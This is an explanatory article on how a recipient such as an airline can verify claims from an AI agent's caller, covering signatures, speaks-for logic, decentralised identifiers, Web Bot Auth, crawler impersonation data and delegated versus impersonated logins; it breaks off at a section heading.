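# Verifiable claims about the caller of an AI agent: what a recipient can check without trusting the sender

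## The parties to a request, and what it means to check a claim

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as searching for flights, filling in forms and paying. Most of these actions involve sending a request to somebody else's system, such as an airline's booking system, a bank's API (its interface for other programs) or another company's agent. The recipient has to decide whether to act on the request. When a person makes the request, the recipient usually relies on a password or a logged-in account. This arrangement suits agents poorly. *AI Identity*, a survey of the field by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that look the same whichever program sends them.

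Northbridge, an invented firm, runs an agent that books travel. The agent sends an airline this message: "Northbridge runs me. I act for Maria. I may spend up to €400 on a flight to Lisbon. Maria approved this €385 fare. I run model M with its safeguards on." Northbridge is the operator, the company or person that runs the agent. Maria is the principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The airline is the recipient. To the airline, the agent, operator and principal are a single caller, meaning whoever is behind the request. The message doesn't mention an issuer, which is a third party, such as a certification authority or a bank, that signs statements about the caller. The airline may accept an issuer's statements about Northbridge and Maria even if it knows neither of them.

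South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, discuss nearly the same purchase. A user could paste her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the budget then holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it. They prefer a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces an explicit limit. They also want the service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs. The airline has to establish all of this, and also whether the approval reported in the message was given and whether the message describes the software correctly.

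When the airline receives them, all five sentences are assertions supported only by the caller's word. Any program can send the name Northbridge. Maria may never have heard of the agent that names her. Only Maria, or whoever looks after her money, can set a €400 limit, and the airline has heard from neither. If she approved the €385 fare, she did so on her phone, where the airline couldn't see it. The sentence about model M is perhaps the weakest, because any language model can produce it, whatever state its safeguards are in.

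Publishing the same statements in a tidier form does not help much. In A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents find and contact one another, the operator publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, address and skills. Otsuka and colleagues point out that these cards are self-declared, so no third party vouches for them and a dishonest operator can publish whatever card it likes. If the operator signs the card, a reader can tell which key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signed card is then a verifiable claim, one whose origin and integrity the recipient can check with a key or an issuer it already accepts, but the signature does not show whether the agent has the skills listed.

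### Keys, signatures and tokens

Most such checks use public-key cryptography. A program generates a pair of very large numbers, the private key and the public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public one would take more computation than anyone has available. To sign a message, software computes a digest of it, a short string of fixed length, and then combines the digest with the private key to produce the digital signature. Anyone who has the public key can check whether the signature matches the message. If somebody changes €385 to €835 in transit, the check fails, and nobody can make a new signature that matches without the private key.

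Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, compare public-key signatures with encryption in which both sides share one key. With a shared key, anyone who can check a message can also produce one, so the airline could forge orders from Northbridge and no outsider could tell. With a public key, the airline can check Northbridge's messages but cannot forge them. It can also forward a signed message to its payment processor, which then has the same assurance about the source as the airline had, even if the message sat for a week on a server that nobody trusts. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for automated visits to websites, puts signatures of this kind on individual requests.

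A public key is only a number, so the airline also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that links a key with a name. A certification authority typically signs the certificate, and the airline can check that signature only if it already has the authority's public key.

Software often presents a token instead, which is a string that a server issues after a login or an approval and that the software attaches to its later requests. OAuth, the standard behind many prompts that ask a user to let an application read her calendar, uses tokens. A bearer token works for anyone who holds a copy. With proof of possession, the token names a public key and the sender must make a new signature with the matching private key at every use, so a thief who has the token but not the private key cannot use it. Otsuka and colleagues describe one such design, a draft submitted to the Internet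 Engineering Task Force (a body that writes internet standards), in which the signature covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, and a nonce, which is a random value used only once.

Someone who records the whole signed request can still send it again, which is called a replay, and the signature will be just as valid the second time. The recipient catches replays by checking the time and the nonce, and rejects requests that are too old or that carry a nonce it has already seen. Lampson and colleagues point out that a statement such as "this key belongs to Northbridge" does no harm if it arrives twice, provided that it is recent, but an order must take effect at most once. Otherwise, two copies of "buy this ticket" would leave Maria with two seats.

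A credential can also specify when it expires and which recipient it is for. An expiry date limits how long a stolen or outdated credential can be used, and in the system of Lampson and colleagues, a chain of credentials expires as soon as any credential in it does. Shorter lifetimes give more protection but require more requests to the issuer. The recipient for which the issuer made the credential is its intended audience. Suppose that Maria's agent also books a hotel, using a bearer token. If the token names no audience, a dishonest hotel employee can present it to the airline and pass for the agent. The airline can prevent this by checking the audience and rejecting a token issued for the hotel.

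### Five steps from a signature to a fact

None of this proves to the airline that anything in the message is true. Getting from a valid signature to a true statement takes a good deal of reasoning, and Lampson and colleagues, then at Digital Equipment Corporation, devised a notation for writing it out. In their notation, people, machines, programs and even keys can "say" things. For a key K, "K says s" means that the statement s arrived with a signature that passes the check under K. (They call every source of statements a "principal", but "speaker" is safer here because the principal in the airline's case is Maria.) "Says" has a looser meaning than in ordinary speech, since "A says s" allows the recipient to proceed as though A had uttered s, even if A was absent and never saw it.

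The second notion is "speaks for". A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, the recipient may conclude that B says it too. With ⊃ for "implies":

(A speaks for B) ⊃ ((A says s) ⊃ (B says s))

The relation can cover some statements and leave out others. Lampson and colleagues mention a version that applies only to requests to read a file, and Northbridge might likewise have a key that speaks for it on bookings and has no standing on its bank account. The last piece comes from Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, who write "A controls s" for the implication (A says s) ⊃ s. It expresses trust in A on the truth of s. Together these give an inference in five steps:

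1. K says s.
2. K speaks for A on s.
3. So A says s.
4. A deserves belief on s: if A says s, then s.
5. So s.

In this example, s is the statement "Northbridge runs the agent that sent this request", K is the key that checks the signature, and A is Northbridge. Cryptography establishes step 1, and steps 3 and 5 follow logically from their premises. The conclusion also depends on steps 2 and 4, and no calculation with K can establish either of them.

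The signature on a certificate only establishes another step 1, this time for the authority's key. To reach step 2, the airline has to run the whole inference again with "K speaks for Northbridge" in place of s. Abadi's slides, *Calculi for Access Control*, give a small example with this structure. B has authority over whether a certain file may be deleted, and also over who speaks for B. If B says that A speaks for B, and A says that the file may be deleted, then it may be deleted. Each conclusion needs a premise about whose statements to accept, including the conclusion that A speaks for B. For the airline, the regress ends at a key that it already holds and has decided to accept. In the simplest arrangement that Lampson and colleagues describe, the proof starts from the assumptions that everyone knows the public key of a single certification authority and trusts that authority to speak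 for every name.

Suppose an intruder copies Northbridge's private key from a badly guarded server. Step 1 still holds, because the arithmetic is the same whoever performs it. Step 2 is now false, because a public key speaks for whoever knows the private key, and two parties know it. The airline can't discover this by checking the signature. It has to rely on the issuer cancelling the certificate early (revocation) or on the certificate expiring. Lampson and colleagues remark that it is very hard to make one source of information both highly secure and highly available, so they split the job. An offline authority signs long-lived certificates, and an online server countersigns them for short periods. A certificate is valid only with both signatures. Someone who takes over the online server cannot use it to create false identities and can at worst delay a revocation.

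A key can also carry the wrong name from the start, if a careless or bribed authority certifies an impostor's key as Northbridge's. The signature is valid and step 2 is false again, but this time Northbridge has lost nothing and may not know there is anything to report. Anyone the airline trusts to say which keys are Northbridge's can, in effect, speak for Northbridge by passing off a key of their own. Lampson and colleagues limit the damage by limiting how far each authority is trusted. Their names form a tree, like folders on a disk, and the authority at the top does not automatically speak for everyone below. A recipient starts from an authority close to itself and takes the shortest path through the tree, so that it relies on as few unfamiliar authorities as possible. This reduces the number of authorities whose errors could hurt the airline, but some remain.

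An honest error can cause a later step to fail. For example, Northbridge may guard its key well and have a correct certificate, but last night an engineer switched off one of the agent's safeguards for a test and forgot to switch it on again. The signed message states that the safeguards are on. Steps 1 to 3 hold, because Northbridge does say so, but step 4 fails. The signature will make it hard for Northbridge to deny later what it said, but it doesn't make the statement any truer. The same problem arises when one party reports another's words. If Northbridge signs "Maria approved this fare", the airline can conclude only that Northbridge says that Maria says so. Lampson and colleagues have a separate operator for such quotation, and they warn that the quoting party "could be mistaken or lying".

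The five steps also do not check whether a request is recent. Abadi and colleagues state that their logic leaves out timestamps and lifetimes and does not explain how anyone comes to believe that a message is recent. In that logic, "says" does not indicate when a statement was made, so a request that an eavesdropper recorded on Monday still passes every step on Friday. The recipient therefore needs the nonce and the expiry date as well as the inference.

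### Who is speaking, what the speaker may do, and whether it is so

Lampson and colleagues define authentication as answering "Who said this?" and authorisation as answering "Who is trusted to access this?" Authentication ends at step 3, and authorisation belongs to step 4. A server typically keeps an access control list of whom it will obey on a given command. Abadi and colleagues read each entry as a formula of the form "A controls s".

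But step 4 covers two different cases, depending on what s is. If s is a command, such as "Charge €385 to Maria's card", the airline has to ask whether the speaker has the right to give it. If s is a description, such as "The agent runs model M with its safeguards on", the airline has to ask whether the speaker knows and is honest. Both have the same form in the notation, which Abadi and colleagues acknowledge does not mark imperatives. Maria gives her approval by saying "I approve", so once the airline knows that it is hearing from her, a rule can settle whether to accept the command. Saying that a safeguard is on does not turn it on, so for a description the airline needs evidence that it is true, or a witness who has such evidence.

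| Sentence in the message | Whose word would count | What the airline has to grant that speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "Northbridge runs me" | Northbridge | Knowledge of which agents are its own |
| "I act for Maria" | Maria | The right to appoint an agent |
| "I may spend up to €400" | Maria, or the bank that holds her money | The right to set the limit |
| "Maria approved this €385 fare" | Maria | The right to approve, and a true view of what she was approving |
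| "I run model M with its safeguards on" | Northbridge, or whoever can inspect the machine | Accurate knowledge of the software at that moment |

A single signature from Northbridge over the whole message would therefore support some sentences more than others. It would be nearly enough to verify the opening sentence. For the three sentences about Maria, it would establish only that Northbridge reports them, unless the airline has separate proof of delegation, meaning that Maria gave the agent authority. The last sentence would still be an assertion, but the airline would know that Northbridge made it.

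South and colleagues add a third term, auditability, to authentication and authorisation. They define it as letting all parties verify that claims and credentials remain unaltered. This is useful, but it shows only that the record is unchanged, so a false statement passes the audit if nobody has altered it since Northbridge signed it. A successful identity check also does not constrain what the agent does next. Otsuka and colleagues observe that an agent with valid credentials can act outside its mandate immediately after presenting them.

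### Identity schemes that call themselves "trustless"

When a recipient checks a claim without trusting the sender, it instead trusts the authority that named the key, the issuer that examined the facts, and whoever maintains the list of cancelled credentials. Some recent proposals for agents appear to require less trust. They use decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which owners generate from their own public keys without asking a registrar. Looking up a DID returns a short document that lists its currently valid keys. Many systems keep these records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The agent also holds verifiable credentials, which are statements about it that issuers have signed.

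*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the word "trustless" in its subtitle. In its design, a "controller", which would be Northbridge in the running example, creates the agent's keys and registers its DID on the Ethereum blockchain. Issuers examine the agent and sign credentials about its origin, model, tools and compliance with regulations. To check the agent, another agent sends it a nonce, which it signs together with its credentials. The checking agent then looks up the DID, tests the signature and the nonce, and confirms that the credentials concern this agent, that they have not expired, and that every issuer is on the checking agent's own list of trusted issuers.

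That list already sits oddly with the subtitle, and the paper's threat model goes further. The guarantee takes for granted that:

- the controller sets up the agent's identity correctly;
- the issuer issues credentials correctly;
- the lookup of a DID returns the right key;
- the signatures, the hash function, the credential system and a watermark that issuers use to recognise the model are all secure.

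To confirm that a legitimate controller stands behind an agent, the issuer also consults a trusted registry or a website with verified domain ownership. Xu and colleagues argue that under these conditions an attacker has only a negligible chance of passing off a false identity. Their argument covers only credentials that the trusted issuer never issued for that agent, so it leaves out any that the issuer issued by mistake or for money, as in the case of the key with the wrong name. The assumption about the controller is more striking, because Northbridge is part of the caller and the scheme therefore also depends on trusting the sender during set-up.

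Their experiments measured speed and cost, which do not bear on any of this. On an Ethereum test network, registering an identifier took about 15 seconds, and would cost an estimated $0.88 on the main network. The full exchange between two agents took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair was running or fifty. The issuer in the prototype is a small program that fills in credential templates and signs them, so the tests could show little about how well a real issuer would judge.

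In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) write that claims "must be verifiable without trusting the claimant", which accurately describes what a signature and an issuer can achieve together. They state six assumptions. Some are mathematical, such as that nobody can forge a signature. Others concern people and machines, such as that fewer than a third of the computers maintaining the ledger are faulty. They make a stronger claim when comparing their system with earlier work, saying that their method of fingerprinting models removes the reliance on third parties. Yet the fingerprint record has fields for an issuer's identifier and signature, and the proposed system includes issuers, which they describe as trusted third parties, such as auditors and model vendors.

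These designs are "trustless" in the link between key and identifier. Because a DID is derived from the public key itself, no certification authority has to certify that link, and no registrar can quietly reassign the identifier to someone else. Step 2 therefore takes almost no work for that link. The airline can tell that today's caller controls the same identifier as the caller who paid promptly last week, and for some purposes that is enough. However, the airline has only tied the key to a long string of characters. Lampson and colleagues insisted in 1992 that access rules have to use names that make sense to people, because nobody can work with raw keys and identifiers. The airline's rules will mention Northbridge, so it has to take someone's word that the identifier belongs to that firm.

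## Which operator sent the request

Of the five sentences in the agent's message, "Northbridge runs me" needs the least outside support, because a statement from Northbridge itself is nearly enough to establish it. The hard part for the airline is telling whether the statement comes from Northbridge. It can judge this by the name the software gives itself, the internet address the software connects from or, if the agent provides one, a signature.

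### Names and addresses

Almost every program that requests a web page sends a User-Agent header, a line of text that names the program. Northbridge's agent might send "NorthbridgeBot/1.0". The airline can then sort its logs by that name or limit how many pages the bot may fetch, without any arrangement with Northbridge. But the sender writes the header, and anyone can copy it. GreyNoise (2026), a security firm that monitors automated scanning, recorded impostors whose header exactly matched that of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler (a program that fetches web pages in bulk). A rule based only on the header cannot distinguish ClaudeBot from these impostors.

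Operators with nothing to hide may also send an uninformative header. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard, note that an operator whose agent drives the Chromium browser may want it to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, while still wanting sites to recognise the agent. Sites may see other cases as less innocent. Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity, and according to Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, its core complaint is that Perplexity's Comet browser identifies itself as ordinary Chrome when an AI agent is at work.

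A request's IP address is harder to fake, because the network sends the reply to that address and a sender who gave a false one would never receive it. Several AI companies publish the address ranges their crawlers use, so a site can check whether a request came from one of them. The site can also look up the name registered for the address and confirm that the name leads back to the same address, which is called a reverse DNS check.

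Address lists need upkeep, though. OpenAI publishes separate lists for three of its bots, and GreyNoise warns that a site with an outdated list will mistake the real crawler for an impostor. A small firm like Northbridge has a more basic problem, since it probably rents its servers. Meunier and Major explain that the cloud company owns the addresses and publishes them as its own, the tenant publishes them again, and very little ties them to the tenant. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive, requires expertise, and may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. Even a very large operator can look anonymous from the outside. Muse, Meta's personal agent, runs on a cloud virtual machine. In a sample of its traffic that the bot-detection firm DataDome examined, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot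 traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026).

### How often the name is false

GreyNoise, Fastly, Cequence and DataDome published figures on false names in 2026. All four sell bot detection or security data, so they gain when site owners worry about impostors, and each sees only the traffic that reaches its own sensors or customers. Even with these shared limits, some of their figures are much stronger evidence than others.

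GreyNoise's evidence is the easiest to check. Between 28 July and 23 August, it recorded requests that used six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity but shared one software fingerprint, a characteristic way of composing a request. All six names came from the same 824 addresses in almost equal volume. GreyNoise fetched the address lists of all four companies and found none of the 824. The senders also requested files where applications store passwords and cloud keys, and under these six names they never requested robots.txt, the file where a site states its rules for crawlers. The real ClaudeBot, measured the same way over the same weeks, requested robots.txt more often than anything else and never requested a file of credentials.

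Google-Extended, one of the six names, is used by publishers in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training. No Google crawler sends it, so all 263,849 sessions that carried it were forgeries. GreyNoise published the 824 addresses and pointed to the companies' lists, so an outsider can repeat the comparison. It saw only incoming requests and does not claim that anyone obtained a file.

GreyNoise's findings prompted Fastly, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, to look for the same thing in its own traffic. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* covers traffic to customers of its bot-management product on one day, 23 September 2026. Fastly counted about 6.3 million requests, from nearly 10,200 addresses, that named a known AI bot, failed the check on their origin and asked for private files. However, roughly 1,600 of those addresses sent 94% of the requests, almost all from one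 cloud provider, and most of them rotated through the same dozen bot names. The total therefore mostly reflects one campaign. Fastly also reports that most AI bot traffic on its network is what it claims to be, a finding that is somewhat more credible because the company sells protection against bots that aren't.

Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports Cequence's finding that one online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a widely used consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors, because the visitors were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The total was about one and a half times the number of visits Cequence counted from genuine agents across five industries that week. The marketplace figure is available only through the press, and the article names neither the marketplace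 nor the agent, so an outsider can check very little of it.

None of this evidence establishes a general rate of impersonation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*, Cequence found that 63% of visits made in the name of Perplexity's agents between May and November were probing for secrets. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) found that nearly 2.4% of requests in the name of PerplexityBot were fraudulent in February, the highest rate for any agent in the comparison. The two firms watched different customers in different months and counted different things. A single busy attacker can also change such a percentage substantially.

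DataDome has also tested how websites respond to false names. It sent requests with a forged ChatGPT-style header to roughly 700,000 sites, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged them, according to DataDome's *The Agentic Threats & Industry Trends Defining 2026 (So Far)* (2026). For a later study, DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026), the firm sent ten kinds of simulated bot from residential addresses to the homepages of 21,491 popular websites. Some of the bots posed as well-known AI services, while others used forged browser fingerprints or automated a real browser. About 65.3% of the sites detected none of the ten, and 2.4% stopped or challenged them all, according to Help Net Security's account of the study, *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026).

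These results are less serious than they sound. A homepage is public, and the owner of a site that lets a fake ChatGPT read it may not care who reads it. The second test also didn't cover any protection reserved for login and payment pages. The tests do suggest that few sites act on a false name when a caller requests the homepage, so an airline that gives trusted names easier treatment beyond the homepage would need its own check.

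Comparing addresses would have been enough to identify the impostors that GreyNoise and Fastly describe. But Fastly's method counts a sender as an impostor only if it fails the origin check, so it could not have found an impostor who passed, for instance by renting a machine within an address range that a careless operator had listed.

### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth identifies a bot by a key instead of an address. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google published the current draft in September 2026 through an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, and its details may still change. They want a site to recognise a bot without earlier contact, which rules out giving each site a shared secret. They consider shared secrets impractical beyond a few partners and insecure as the number of sites grows.

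Northbridge generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its website. The agent then signs selected parts of each request. Suppose that at ten o'clock it sends the airline the message about Maria's flight, with the booking details attached. A careful signature would cover the following:

| Signed part | Value in Northbridge's request | What it pins down |
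|---|---|---|
| Method | POST | The kind of request, here one that submits data |
| Host | airline.example | The site for which the agent made the signature |
| Path | /bookings | The page or function on that site |
| Content-Digest | A digest of the message and booking details | The body of the request |
| Signature-Agent | northbridge.example | Where Northbridge publishes its keys |
| Created and expires | 10:00:00 and 10:01:00 | The period in which the signature is valid |
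| Key identifier | A digest of the public key | Which published key to use |
| Nonce | A random value | This one signature, if the airline keeps a record |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | The protocol |

The draft requires a signature to cover the host or the full web address, the Signature-Agent entry, both timestamps, the key identifier and the tag. The agent can choose whether to cover the method, the path, the digest of the body and the nonce, unless the airline asks for them.

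The airline checks the request as follows:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent address and the key identifier. At this point the address is an assertion, since the sender can write any address there.
2. It looks in its own records for that address together with that key. If it does not have the pair, it fetches the directory from northbridge.example over an encrypted connection that authenticates the host. It must not follow a redirect to another site.
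3. It picks out the key that matches the identifier. If the directory has no such key, the airline may not attribute the request to northbridge.example.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and tests the signature with the key. It also computes the digest of the body afresh, to catch any change to the booking details on the way.
5. It checks the expiry time and, if it keeps a record of nonces, confirms that it has not seen this one before.

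In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the directory supplies the premise that the key "speaks for" northbridge.example. The airline accepts the directory because a certification authority has vouched for the website's certificate, so the scheme still depends on a conventional authority.

If the directory is offline and the airline has no stored copy, the airline can't check the signature, which may still be valid. Meunier and Major therefore tell recipients to distinguish "unverified" from "invalid". The site handles an unverified request with whatever checks it used before.

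The second step looks up the key and the address as a pair, because searching by key alone could let one operator pass as another. Suppose a dishonest operator, Southgate, publishes its own key at southgate.example and makes an ordinary visit to the airline, which stores the key. Southgate then signs a new request with the same key but writes northbridge.example in the Signature-Agent entry. If the airline searches its records by key alone, it finds the key, verifies the signature and attributes the request to Northbridge. Northbridge could not notice or prevent this, because the airline never visits its directory. If the airline searches for the pair, it finds no record of Southgate's key under Northbridge's address, fetches Northbridge's directory and finds that the key isn't there.

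### Reused signatures and stolen keys

A signature that covers only the host meets the draft's minimum but is weak. Suppose the agent signs this way and sets the signature to expire in 24 hours, the longest period Meunier and Major recommend. At 10 a.m. it asks the airline for a list of flights to Lisbon. Encryption hides the request from people on the network, but a dishonest employee at a company that relays the airline's traffic can read it, and he copies the signature and its accompanying headers. At 3 p.m. he attaches them to his own request, which orders an €835 seat.

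The airline rebuilds the signed text and finds the same host, Signature-Agent address and times, so the signature matches. The path and body have changed, but the signature doesn't cover them. Until ten o'clock the next morning, the copied signature works as a bearer token for anything Northbridge is allowed to do at this airline. It won't work at the hotel, because the host is different.

With the fuller signature in the table, the check would fail if the employee changed the path or the fare. He could still resend the original booking unchanged within its one minute of validity. The airline would catch that if it remembered nonces, but the draft lets each site decide whether to require them. Meunier and Major also don't require a digest of the body. They explain that most bots only fetch pages, and that an agent sending a large body would have to hold all of it in memory before signing.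 This is reasonable for a crawler, but an agent that spends money should sign the body.

Theft of the private key itself is more serious. Suppose the airline fetches Northbridge's directory at 8.55 on Monday, a thief copies the private key at 9.00, and Northbridge removes the public key from its directory at 9.10. The sample directory in the draft allows recipients to keep their copy for a day, so the airline may accept the thief's requests until 8.55 on Tuesday. Northbridge cannot reach every site that holds a copy. Meunier and Major state that removing a key is not revocation and that their document defines no revocation mechanism.

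Short signature lifetimes, which they call the only remedy that works faster, help against someone who has copied a signature but not against someone who has stolen the private key. The thief can set his own creation and expiry times and keep signing new requests for as long as the airline accepts the key. The airline can shorten that period by fetching the directory more often, but this adds traffic and makes the airline more dependent on Northbridge's server. The draft forbids recipients to discard stored keys just because a directory fails to load, since otherwise an outage at Northbridge would cancel its keys everywhere at once.

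### What a valid signature leaves open

When every check succeeds, the airline knows that a holder of a key published at northbridge.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say that this does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether the request is authorised.

The airline wants to know which firm operates the bot, but the protocol identifies only a web address. Anyone can register northbridge-travel.example and sign every request correctly. Northbridge might also sign requests for agents that its customers control. The risk of misidentifying the operator is greater when it publishes its keys on an ordinary page instead of at the fixed location, which the draft permits. The encrypted connection then authenticates the host but not whoever wrote the page, so on a shared hosting service the keys may belong to one of the tenants.

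Some requests involve more than one company. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser that another party runs. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The recipient can then tell that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act on its behalf.

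As with a decentralised identifier, the airline has to rely on somebody's statement, perhaps in a contract, that northbridge.example belongs to the firm Northbridge. It needs to do this only once, and can then recognise the firm's requests even if Northbridge changes its keys or moves to another cloud provider. Meunier and Major give this continuity as the first aim of the protocol. The protocol is for operators who want sites to recognise them, and Meunier and Major do not try to stop an operator with a bad record from abandoning its address for a new one.

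A request from a correctly identified operator can still be malicious, as two incidents in DataDome's review of early 2026 show. In one, a request from a verified Meta address, correctly labelled as Meta's crawler, carried a malicious script aimed at a tourism site. In the other, a request from a documented OpenAI address tried to inject commands into the database of a financial news site. DataDome attributes both to attackers who used the companies' systems to send the requests. Both requests would have passed a check on the operator, and also a signature check if the companies' systems had signed them.

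### Descriptions that operators write themselves

An operator can also publish a description of its agent, such as an A2A Agent Card. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines a similar file for Web Bot Auth, the Signature Agent Card. Its fields, nearly all optional, include the agent's name, logo and contact address, the User-Agent header to expect, the purpose for which the agent collects data and the rate at which it sends requests. Northbridge's card might state that its agent acts only when a user asks it to and never sends more than two requests a second. Otsuka and colleagues' objection to A2A's Agent Cards, that no third party stands behind the contents, applies equally to the Signature Agent Card.

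The airline can test some of this against its own logs. If the agent sends forty requests a second, the card is wrong, and the airline has specific evidence for a complaint. It can't verify the stated purpose, because it can't see what happens to the data after they leave its site.

A signed card can also mislead. Southgate could publish one at southgate.example with "Northbridge" in the name field and a copy of Northbridge's logo. The draft requires the identifier inside a card to match the address from which the recipient fetched it. Southgate's card would meet this requirement because the identifier is Southgate's own, and the signature would verify with Southgate's key. But an airline employee looking at a dashboard of names and logos would see Northbridge. The airline should therefore base its rules on the address, not the name.

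Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may add properties that aren't theirs to a registry, which is a list of addresses of such cards, and they require recipients to verify any signatures present. This reveals when someone has altered another operator's signed card, but not when an operator has signed a false description of itself. A registry can help with that only if its maintainers examine the entries. The format is a plain list that can sit in a public code repository. Cloudflare keeps a directory of known bots and agents that has passed 800 entries and receives around 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026). A site that admits agents because they are in this directory is trusting Cloudflare's account of them.

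Self-published descriptions are nonetheless spreading because they spare operators from registering with each site. The Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and the software company Sierra published in draft in October 2026, lets a business verify which agent is calling. *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one implementation, in which the business identifies the agent by the same type of metadata file, without prior registration.

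### Agents that do not sign

Google is the clearest example of a large operator that signs requests, but it signs only some of them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks for them, carry signatures under the address agent.bot.goog. Google calls this experimental and advises sites to keep using IP addresses, reverse DNS and the User-Agent header as their main checks. An unsigned request in the name of Google-Agent may still be genuine, because Google is "not yet signing every request", according to a passage quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Testing New Bot Authorization Standard*.

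Support on the receiving side may be easier to get. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains that the company, which handles web traffic for other firms, verifies the signatures before requests reach the customer's servers and lets the customer decide whether to allow, challenge or block the bot. An airline that uses this service doesn't have to manage keys, but it does have to trust Akamai's result.

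Many agents do not identify themselves reliably. In February 2026, DataDome reported that 80% rely on the User-Agent header and offer no published addresses, reverse DNS or signatures. Some are hard to recognise as agents at all. Help Net Security describes a case from Cequence in which new automated traffic appeared on a telecoms carrier's websites the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. The traffic grew to between 19,000 and 32,000 requests a day. The software signed in to customers' accounts, looked at their bills and put devices in shopping carts. It imitated a normal desktop browser, but Cequence recognised it by how quickly it adopted a browser update. About 98% of the traffic used the new version within roughly 48 hours, while the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it. Such a fast change is what one would expect if a single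 operator were updating all its machines together. Cequence judged the traffic automated but not malicious.

Software tools can make such agents harder to spot. Browsers controlled by automation software are supposed to set a marker showing that they are automated. According to DataDome, Microsoft changed its widely used automation tool Playwright in June 2025 so that the marker reads "false" when an AI agent controls the browser, as it does when a person does.

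Some operators have not adopted the signing standard, which is still a draft. Others may choose not to sign because they fear that a site will refuse an agent it recognises, as Amazon and JPMorgan Chase have refused Muse. Signing would also reduce the privacy of a person who runs her own agent, because every site could recognise her by her published key. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to an identifiable individual, and say that operators who want to remain unidentified should not use the protocol.

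The airline cannot learn anything about the sender from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, including those from people booking their own flights. Meunier and Major write that a recipient cannot infer from a missing signature that the sender is automated, human or trying to evade detection. The airline could draw a conclusion only if it knew more, for example if Northbridge had told it that every genuine request would carry a signature.

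The draft allows the airline's site to refuse an unsigned request and reply with a list of the parts it wants signed, including a nonce. If Northbridge's agent has a key, it can resend the booking with a signature that meets those terms. If no signed request follows, the airline still doesn't know whether it has turned away an impostor or an honest agent whose software cannot sign.

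## On whose behalf the agent acts

A valid signature from Northbridge shows only that Northbridge says the agent acts for Maria, and it could say the same about any of the airline's customers. The airline needs evidence from Maria herself. She can give the agent her password so that it logs in as her and the airline sees only Maria (impersonation), or she can arrange for the agent to have a credential that names both her and the agent (delegation).

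### Logging in as Maria

An agent that has Maria's password can log in to the airline's website and get the same session she would. The airline's server treats every later request in that session as hers, and its log records the agent's flight booking as Maria's. The agent never has to say that it acts for her. The airline has learned only that the sender knows her password, which could be true of Maria, her agent or a thief.

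The agent can now do whatever the account permits. Maria wanted a flight to Lisbon, but the agent could also change her passport details or cancel her trip in December. To revoke its access, she has to change her password, and if she disputes a booking, the log can't show whether she or the agent made it. The National Law Review (2026) describes the same problem with bank accounts, where an agent that logs in with the customer's password has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. It adds that such access defeats multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

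Impersonation can also mislead a recipient about what the caller can do. South and colleagues imagine a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with her ordinary credentials. The portal opens the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, as it would for her. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had identified the caller as a text-only agent, it could have requested that a human review the video.

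Some agents impersonate their users by design. Meta wrote that browsing by Muse, its personal agent, "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Muse runs a real Chromium browser, so the website records an ordinary customer session.

Banks have long had a better arrangement for human helpers. Under the version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May, a customer can appoint a delegate, who enrols separately and has their own username and password. The customer can limit one delegate to viewing an account and allow another to make transactions, and the bank can end a delegate's access without affecting the customer's login. The customer is still responsible for everything her delegates do, including transactions she didn't want, but the bank can tell who acted.

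### A token with two names in it

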